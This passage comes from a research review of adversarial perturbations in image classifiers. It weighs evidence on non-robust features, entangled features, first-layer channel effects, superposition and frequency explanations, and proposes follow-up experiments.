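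Crawford and colleagues estimate which of the two kinds of perturbation an ordinary attack produces by checking whether the perturbation changes the output of other networks. For each network they attack, they train four more of the same design from different starting weights and average their class probabilities. They measure how far these averages move between the clean image and its attacked copy, then divide by the typical distance between clean images of the original class and the target class. If an attack on a cat image moves the averages by 0.08, and clean cat and dog images are typically 0.8 apart, the score is 0.1. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the other networks' output about as much as the typical difference between the two classes.

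The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that score below 0.1. These attacks are probably bugs in Nakkiran's sense. All the networks are ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware training adjusts the weights so that the loss stays low even when the weights change slightly.

| Epsilon | Standard | Sharpness-aware | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
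| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on a standard network mostly exploit quirks specific to that network, while strong ones almost always change features that other networks share. Sharpness-aware training removes many of the quirks but leaves the shared features as fragile as before. Manipulating those features takes an average epsilon of 0.013 (about 3/255) under either standard or sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 (about 13/255) under adversarial training.

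If ImageNet networks behave like these, the 16/255 perturbations that Sumiyasu and colleagues used mostly contained features that predict other classes in ordinary photographs. ImageNet photographs have far more pixels than CIFAR-10 ones, so the switch may happen at a different epsilon, perhaps a smaller one. The result also complicates the proposal to repeat their measurements at 1/255, since the weaker perturbations might differ in kind as well as in size.

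Crawford and colleagues also tested how easily each kind of perturbation stops working by flipping, cropping and slightly rotating the attacked images and changing their colours. Images attacked with ordinary PGD at 16/255 kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to their original class 85.7% of the time.

This is relevant to the objection that masking disables the attack. Strong perturbations evidently survive some disturbances, though covering half the image with grey patches is much harsher than cropping or rotating it. The same finding may also help explain why deleting pixels corrected so many labels in the tests by Ren and colleagues, who stopped each attack at its first success. An attack stopped that early is more likely to depend on a quirk that a small disturbance removes.

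The score is imperfect because it counts any change in the other networks' output, even one that confuses them without favouring the target class. A perturbation can also carry a useful feature and still score low if only the attacked network learned that feature. Crawford and colleagues expect most perturbations to fall between the two extremes.

### Usefulness under other training methods

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a pattern can help with classification without being truly useful. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless marker planted in training images so that a network associates it with a class. In their view, a real feature should be useful under several training methods.

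They tested ordinary training with labels and three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. After training without labels, they fixed the network's weights and trained a simple classifier on its internal features. They divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy from natural images, then took the lowest ratio across the four methods.

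They made their training images differently from the relabelled ones, using another procedure by Ilyas and colleagues. They started from an unrelated photograph and changed its pixels until a network's last-layer features matched those of a target image. A standard network produces images with mostly non-robust features, and an adversarially trained one produces images with mostly robust features. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. If natural images gave 90% accuracy, a ratio of 0.307 would mean about 28%.

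Patterns extracted from networks trained without labels were just as specialised to their training method. A network trained on images carrying patterns from another, contrastively trained network reached 60.0% accuracy with contrastive training, but only 18.7% with ordinary labelled training. Attacks also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

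These results show that non-robust features are less general than the features people notice, but not that non-robust features fail to predict the class. The perturbed images mainly depict an unrelated object, with a faint pattern added. Without labels, nothing directs the network to the pattern, so the network may ignore it however well it predicts the class. The network could also ignore a clearly visible cue. For example, contrastive learning often alters the colours of the two copies of an image, which discourages the network from using colour, even though colour helps to identify a strawberry.

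The comparison with backdoors also fails to explain why the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on relabelled images learned to classify clean images, which contain no perturbation. A planted marker teaches a network to respond to the marker but teaches it nothing about clean images.

The boundary between training methods is not absolute either. Li and colleagues attacked an image classifier whose accuracy was 78.5%. An attack designed for contrastive learning lowered the accuracy only to 70.3%, while one aimed at the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. But a simplified contrastive attack, which just moved the network's internal features as far as possible, lowered it to 33.2%.

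### Entangled features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, take a position between these two. They suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A person would not recognise such a part by itself, but would recognise the larger pattern it belongs to. The alternative is that non-robust features respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to the visible object.

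To decide between these possibilities, they trained networks on images relabelled so that only non-robust features were useful, then tested them on images built to contain only robust features. They made the test images with the matching procedure described above, using adversarially trained networks. If non-robust features were separate artefacts, a network that relied on them should do no better than chance on these images. The table shows accuracy on test images made with increasingly robust networks, from an L2 limit of 1/16 to 1.

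| Dataset | New labels in training | Clean test images | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | fixed rule | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet, nine classes | random | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, nine classes | fixed rule | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

The fixed-rule figures matter most, because leaked robust features would push those networks' accuracy below chance. The networks scored about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing on the ImageNet photographs, but beat chance by only 1 to 4 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence because Springer and colleagues report one figure per test set and don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

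The test also assumes that its images contain no useful non-robust features, which is doubtful. If this were true, a standard network trained on such images should become robust. Crawford and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. Under perturbations of 3/255, the network's accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. At 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, so the images must have contained them.

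Crawford and colleagues take the above-chance accuracy as a sign that robust features are made up of many non-robust ones, as entanglement implies. If so, nobody could build an image that contains only robust features. But artefacts that survived the matching procedure would also explain the accuracy, so the experiment cannot distinguish entanglement from incomplete removal.

If features are entangled, the contrast between meaningful and spurious cooperation is less clear. After a perturbation changes the texture of a dog's nose, the network could still combine the same nose, eye and ear patches, but with the nose patch now supporting "cat". Interaction measurements would show this as a reversal of existing cooperation. But if the nose fits inside a single patch, much of the change might not appear as an interaction at all.

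Entanglement also makes adversarial perturbations more likely to target local parts than global shapes. Springer and colleagues' examples of entangled features are all small details of animals' faces.

### What people can see in a perturbation

A perturbation computed on one standard network usually looks like noise. Li and colleagues confirmed this without a photograph that could hide the pattern. They started from random noise and matched the last-layer features of a standard network, and the result still looked like noise. When they matched the features of an adversarially trained network instead, recognisable parts of the object appeared.

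Other methods do bring out visible content. *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (Jalwana and colleagues, 2020) built up a single perturbation over many steps to push different images towards the same class. Even with standard networks, the perturbation gradually began to show recognisable features of that class. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) averaged the perturbations that many networks produced for the same photograph. After untargeted attacks, the average mostly showed features of the object already in the photograph, apparently masking them. After targeted attacks, features of the target class were more common. The recognisable part could still fool networks when it was cut out and used alone.

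Averaging works because it cancels whatever differs from network to network. Suppose each perturbation has a shared part of size 1 and a random part ten times as large. Averaging 100 of them leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the random part to about 1, so a pattern too faint to see in any single perturbation becomes visible.

This is the best evidence that perturbations have content a person could recognise, but it gives little support to the idea that they create global shapes. Sumiyasu and colleagues used an untargeted attack, where the visible content comes mainly from the true object. The perturbation may follow a shark's whole outline, but that outline was already in the photograph, and the perturbation weakens the existing evidence of the shark. Targeted attacks do add features of another class, but a person can recognise an animal from a beak or a pair of eyes, without a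 complete outline.

The interaction measurements also used perturbations from one network at a time. In the example above, the recognisable part makes up only about 1% of such a perturbation's squared size. It may still produce much of the perturbation's effect, but nobody has tested whether it causes the strongly negative interactions at high orders. To test this, an experimenter could add the averaged pattern and the remainder to the photograph separately, each scaled to lower the true class's score by the same amount, and measure the interactions for both.

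### Patterns found without an attack

Researchers can also find features that mislead a network in a dataset, without computing a perturbation. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to certain labels and used statistical controls to discard those that could be due to chance. They report that the remaining patterns change networks' predictions in predictable ways, affect particular classes more selectively than general corruptions do, and work on different architectures. The patterns behave much like a backdoor, although nobody planted them.

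These findings support the view of Ilyas and colleagues that part of the vulnerability lies in the data, but they don't show that I-FGSM or PGD exploits the same patterns. One could check this by comparing how strongly each pattern appears in ordinary perturbations aimed at its linked class with how strongly it appears in those aimed at other classes.

Mandal and colleagues call such patterns spurious even though they predict the label, because the link may exist only in the dataset. The relabelling experiment cannot rule this out, because its clean test images come from the same collection as the training images. A pattern that predicts "cat" in both sets could be a lasting property of cats or a result of how people photographed them.

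### Harmful, unpredictive or meaningless

The table shows how the three meanings of "spurious" apply to patterns from these experiments and to the sea behind the merganser, which Cheng and colleagues called a global texture.

| Pattern | Harms the true class's score | Predicts a class in clean images | Recognisable to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong PGD perturbation from one network | yes | usually | rarely |
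| Nakkiran's perturbation | yes | hardly at all | probably not |
| Perturbation averaged over many networks | yes | probably | often |
| Sea behind a merganser | no | yes | yes |

The negative interactions measured by Sumiyasu and colleagues could show only harm to the true class, which any strong attack must cause in some form. The claim would be more informative if the cooperation were also unpredictive, but the experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that it is predictive at the epsilon they used. Much of what the perturbation adds is probably real evidence for a class that the image does not show.

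None of these experiments measured cooperation, however. A network trained on relabelled images might learn the target class from hundreds of separate local clues that simply add up, as in the example with 100 weak features. BagNets could test this, because they cannot combine patterns across their small squares. An experimenter could perturb and relabel the training images using a ResNet-50, train a BagNet on them and test it on clean photographs. If the BagNet did nearly as well as a ResNet-50 trained on the same images, local clues would be enough to learn the target class. If it did much worse, even after allowing for its lower accuracy when trained on clean photographs, the perturbations would have to contain class features that span larger parts of the image.

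## Activations and frequencies in attacked images

Interactions between patches describe how a network's output depends on its input, but not what happens in between. Researchers have looked at the activations inside attacked networks to see where the error arises. These activations could also help show whether a perturbation triggers the network's existing class detectors or produces new combinations of features.

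### Attacked channels in the first layer

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested which channels of the first convolutional layer carry an attack. They ran a network on a clean image and its attacked copy, replaced some of the clean image's first-layer channels with those from the attacked copy, and passed the mixture through the remaining layers. They used only images the network had classified correctly. Their attack, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reduced accuracy on these images to zero.

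| Network | Images | First-layer channels | Channels replaced | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | handwritten 3s and 7s | 16 | 7 | over 70 points |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1 | 19 points |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 3 | 98 points |
| EfficientNetV2 | ten ImageNet classes | 32 | 4 | over 50 points |

Most of the 560 possible sets of three channels from ResNet-20's 16 barely affected its accuracy, so much of the harm comes from a few channels.

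Replacing the worst three channels together causes a 98-point drop, far more than three times the largest single-channel drop of 19 points. Cooperation between channels could explain this, but so could simple addition of their effects. For example, if the true class's score leads by 5 and each attacked channel reduces that lead by 2, attacking one channel leaves the label unchanged, while attacking three reduces the lead by 6 and changes the label.

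The formula for interactions between patches could settle the question, with channels as the players and the true class's lead as the reward. This would not require grey masks, because the network would always receive the whole photograph. Coppola and Lee ran ResNet-20 on every combination of its 16 channels, as this calculation requires, but they report only accuracy and the overall size of the change in the class scores, not which class gained.

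The experiment also cannot separate local from global patterns, because replacing a channel brings in the perturbation across the whole image.

The most harmful channels tended to have filters with larger weights, which amplify any change in the pixels. Coppola and Lee repeated the test on ResNet-20 with two other attacks, one of which uses only the network's outputs. Accuracy collapsed only after they replaced almost all the channels, but ranking the combinations by their effect on the class scores gave nearly the same order. That order seems to depend more on the network's filters than on any pattern specific to one attack.

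Adversarial training changes the first layer in a way that could counter this amplification. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared 71 adversarially trained networks with standard networks of the same architectures. Almost all the adversarially trained networks had many first-layer filters that add up the colour values of a single pixel. Followed by ReLU, such a filter can act as a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.10 and a perturbation raises the filter's output from 0.02 to 0.06, the next layer receives zero either way.

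Gavrikov and Keuper plotted the activations of one such network and found that these filters removed the perturbation from parts of the picture, such as the cat or the background. They did not compare the first layers of ImageNet networks, which use larger filters. In the other layers, the two kinds of ImageNet network differed much less than the two kinds of CIFAR-10 network did.

### Units that favour the target class

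In *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022) attacked ten convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using I-FGSM and an evolutionary attack. Both attacks aimed at a chosen target class, with an epsilon of 8/255. The evolutionary attack starts with 40 copies of a photograph and changes pixels at random. It then keeps and recombines the copies with the highest predicted probability of the target class.

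The researchers analysed 437 cases in which both attacks pushed this probability to at least 0.999, so their results describe very confident errors.

Each class score is a weighted sum of the units in the layer before it, so a unit with a positive weight for "canoe" raises the "canoe" score when it becomes more active. The table shows what I-FGSM did to these units in ResNet-50.

| Units grouped by weight | Activation rose | Activation fell | Average change |
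|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the target class | 73.2% | 26.8% | +0.32 |
| Negative for the target class | 47.7% | 52.3% | −0.05 |
| Positive for the original class | 45.6% | 54.4% | −0.05 |
| Negative for the original class | 66.1% | 33.9% | +0.20 |

The units that supported the original class hardly changed on average. Chitic and colleagues conclude that the attacks mostly leave existing evidence in place and add evidence for the target class and against the original one. This is evidence against the idea that attacks, at least targeted ones, work mainly by destroying meaningful cooperation between features.

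A simpler explanation for the asymmetry may be that these activations in ResNet-50 cannot fall below zero, so a unit that is almost inactive in the clean image can rise much more than it can fall. The first and last rows also overlap, because the same unit can contribute positively to the target class and negatively to the original class.

These units and their weights existed before the attack, so in one sense the perturbation triggers existing detectors. But it might activate a different combination of them than clean photographs of the target class do. An experimenter could check by comparing the activations for attacked images with those for clean photographs of that class. If they matched, the attack would be imitating the target class, but if it activated units that clean photographs never activate together, it would be creating a new combination.

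The increase in activation among units that favour the target class is specific to the attacked network. When Chitic and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the I-FGSM images made to fool DenseNet-121, activation increased in 52.3% of these units and decreased in 47.6%. In the convolutional layers, the changes looked the same for attacks as for random noise, so their method does not show how evidence for the target class builds up from layer to layer.

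### The size of the harmful patterns

Chitic and colleagues also copied single squares from an attacked image into the clean one. Almost every square, even one 16 pixels wide, raised the probability of the target class and lowered that of the original class. No square produced the target label by itself.

They then cut whole images into tiles and shuffled the tiles, much as in the test proposed earlier for global shape. The table shows how often the networks chose the original or the target class.

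| Tile width | Clean: original | I-FGSM: original | I-FGSM: target | Evolutionary: original | Evolutionary: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 18.0% | 5.3% | 0.3% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| 56 pixels | 67.6% | 15.8% | 14.1% | 39.3% | 0.4% |
| 112 pixels | 88.4% | 22.3% | 41.8% | 62.3% | 4.5% |

With four large tiles, 88.4% of clean photographs kept their label, but only 41.8% of the I-FGSM images kept the target label. The evidence for the target class therefore depends more on the arrangement of the image than the evidence for the real object does. This gives some support to the claim that attacks create large patterns.

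The harm to the original class survived shuffling much better, with only 22.3% of the I-FGSM images returning to their original label. Local patterns may therefore be enough to suppress the true class, even if support for a new class needs larger regions. The suppression is more relevant to Sumiyasu and colleagues' results because they measured interactions for the true class after an untargeted attack.

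The test lacks the control described earlier, a new attack on the shuffled photograph, which might restore the target label just as confidently.

Chitic and colleagues conclude that features of the target class build up significantly only in regions of at least 56 by 56 pixels. A region of that size covers 16 of the 256 patches used to measure interactions, so an effect that depended on the whole region would appear mainly in high-order interactions even though it wasn't global.

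In 64.3% of cases, an I-FGSM perturbation lowered another network's probability for the original class more when the perturbed image was cut into 56-pixel tiles and shuffled than when it was whole. The researchers infer that perturbations are less specific to one network at this scale. But shuffling also makes networks less certain, and the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 1.

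To test for changes in texture, the researchers used a BagNet that processes images only in squares 17 pixels wide. On images made with I-FGSM to fool ResNet-50, the BagNet's average probability for the original class fell by 0.22, while that for the target class rose by only 0.001. They conclude that changes in texture are a side effect of the attack. The result shows that the attack added little target texture that another network could recognise, but it does not rule out a role for texture, because the BagNet could have missed fine patterns that only ResNet-50 responds to.

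### Features with overlapping directions

Another explanation is that features overlap in the way a network stores them. A layer with 512 units represents an image as a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a feature can be a direction in that space instead of a single unit. If the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. Researchers call this way of storing features superposition and the partial activation interference. ResNet-18, for example, has to separate the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with only 512 dimensions in the layer before its class scores.

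*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked this arrangement to attacks. In its small artificial networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation best exploits the overlap between features. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the principle. Suppose a network receives evidence for "cat", "dog" and "boat" and must choose the class with the most. It stores the three amounts together as one point, using the directions (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−0.71, 0.71) for boat. It computes each class score by multiplying the point by that class's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products.

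| | Evidence: cat, dog, boat | Stored point | Cat score | Dog score | Boat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0, 0.9, 0.0 | (1.00, 0.90) | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.07 |
| Attacked | 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 | (0.93, 0.97) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The attacker adds a little evidence for "boat", and the answer changes from "cat" to "dog", although the evidence for "cat" is still the largest. With three dimensions and no overlap, the same change would have raised only the "boat" score.

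Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best perturbation of a given L2 length changes each input in proportion to how well its direction matches the dog direction minus the cat direction, here (−1, 1). The "cat", "dog" and "boat" inputs therefore change in the ratio −1 : +1 : +1.41. The "boat" input changes most, even though that class seems unrelated to the error. If the boat direction were (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the other two, the attack would not change the "boat" input.

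In their artificial networks, PGD found almost exactly these perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). When the researchers stored more classes in two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. But adding classes also adds close competitors, so overlap may not explain the whole decline.

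Attacks transferred between networks that arranged their features alike. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the training data determined which features tended to occur together, the networks arranged them nearly identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

### Tests on image networks

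Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow extra layer before the class scores. They mainly used vision transformers but repeated the experiment with ResNet-50. For each attack, they compared the change in each class score predicted from the overlap with how strongly the perturbation actually pushed that score, excluding the original and target classes. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. Overlap is the average cosine similarity between class directions, ignoring its sign, and the attacks in the last column used an epsilon of 2/255.

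| Dimensions in the extra layer | ResNet-50: overlap | ResNet-50: correlation | Transformer: clean accuracy | Transformer: attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The theory correctly predicts that the correlation rises as the layer narrows, but much of the rise is hard to avoid. With two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so pushing the image towards one class changes the other scores in a fixed pattern. If the class directions were spread evenly and the attack moved the stored point in a random direction that favoured the target over the original class, the correlation would still average about 0.64.

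The last column is a greater problem for the theory as a general explanation. Widening the layer greatly reduced the overlap but raised the transformer's attacked accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues take the flat figures as a sign that vulnerability is not simply a lack of capacity. The figures also suggest that overlap between the classes in this layer shapes the attack but is not the main reason it succeeds. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

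These experiments cover trained convolutional networks, but only on small images and with the artificial narrow layer. The networks tested without this layer were transformers, and the researchers applied stronger regularisation to reduce the number of dimensions those networks used.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study ImageNet-trained networks without adding a layer to them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned collection. With the same number of features, the autoencoders reproduced the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than those of a standard ResNet-18.

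Gorton and Lewis infer that adversarial training reduces superposition, and they know of no other change that would have this effect. An obvious candidate is the simpler features that Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen found in adversarially trained networks, since simpler activations should be easier to reproduce whether or not features overlap. The paper's description of the networks is also confusing, because it gives the four stages of ResNet-18 widths of 256 to 2,048 channels, which are the widths of the stages in ResNet-50.

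They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active in 100,000 images of each kind.

| Part of the network | Clean | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. If PGD only made an image resemble a clean member of the wrong class, the count should stay near the clean level of 126. The increase is the best evidence here that attacks produce unusual combinations of features. Gavrikov and Keuper cite a consistent earlier finding that attacked images activate a network's channels more uniformly and more strongly.

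The count could also rise because the autoencoder learned its features from ordinary images and uses more features to describe any unfamiliar activation. Running it on images with random noise, scaled to shift the activations as much as the attack does, would test this.

### Overlap without cooperation between patches

A network can have superposition without spurious cooperation, and vice versa. In the example with the cat, the dog and the boat, the inputs do not interact, just as they don't in the earlier classifier that only adds them up, but the attack still succeeds because the features overlap.

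Overlap can produce interactions once the network has thresholds. Gorton and Lewis point out that a network can learn to filter out small amounts of interference, but an attacker can combine many small amounts to exceed the threshold. Suppose each of 256 patches adds 0.001 to a feature that favours a wrong class, and the feature stays off until the total exceeds 0.25. The feature turns on only when at least 251 patches are visible, which gives the true class a negative interaction at order 249. Many features with slightly different thresholds would spread this effect over the highest orders, where Sumiyasu and colleagues found strongly negative values.

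Cooperation of this kind would be new, and spurious in every sense, but it would not need a shape or texture. The 256 contributions could be unrelated specks connected only by the direction they share inside the network. Superposition therefore gives some support to the second part of the claim, that perturbations create cooperation, but offers an alternative to the third, that the cooperation consists of global shapes and textures.

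Nobody appears to have measured both quantities in the same network. An experimenter could train ResNets with narrow layers of different widths, match the attacks by their effect on the true class's score, and measure the interactions. If overlap causes the negative high-order values, those values should move toward zero as the layers widen.

### Low and high frequencies

Frequency describes how quickly pixel values change across an image. A Fourier transform expresses the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In an image 224 pixels wide, a wave with two cycles repeats every 112 pixels, and a wave with 56 cycles repeats every 4 pixels. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form fine detail.

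Low and high frequencies correspond poorly to global and local structure, respectively. A fine weave that covers the whole picture is a global texture with a high frequency. A soft blotch in one corner is local, even though it consists mostly of low frequencies. The sharp outline of an object needs both low and high frequencies.

Frequency also differs from interaction order. A pattern with a 4-pixel period repeats within a single 14-pixel patch, so it may hardly affect interactions between patches, even if it covers the entire image.

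Findings differ on which frequencies contain most of a perturbation's energy. Chitic and colleagues found that I-FGSM perturbations on ImageNet consist mainly of low frequencies, while those of the evolutionary attack are spread evenly over the spectrum. They cite *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020), which found mostly high frequencies on CIFAR-10, and attribute the difference to CIFAR-10's much smaller images. They also cite Yin and colleagues (2019), who used both datasets and concluded that adversarial perturbations are not necessarily high-frequency.

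Whether a perturbation counts as low-frequency or high-frequency can also depend on the method of comparison. Chitic and colleagues got their low-frequency result from the spectrum of the perturbation alone. When they instead subtracted the spectrum of the clean image from that of the attacked one, the difference was larger at high frequencies, where photographs contain little energy.

They removed one frequency band at a time from the attacked images to see which frequencies cause the error. Removing low frequencies usually reduced the probability of the target class more than removing high ones. But low frequencies also mattered most for recognising the clean photographs, so the result does not identify anything specific to attacks.

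Ren and colleagues say their experiments show that high-order interactions explain what attacks disturb better than high frequencies do. This may be true, but if I-FGSM perturbations on ImageNet consist mainly of low frequencies, high frequency is a weak explanation to compare them with. Interactions also have a built-in advantage because they are computed from the output of the network that the attack was designed to fool, while a spectrum depends only on the pixels.

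A fairer comparison would use the network's output to measure both frequency bands and interactions. An experimenter could remove each frequency band from clean and attacked images, record how the true class's score changes, and test whether these changes distinguish the two kinds of image as well as interactions do. The comparison should include several attacks and random noise of the same size.
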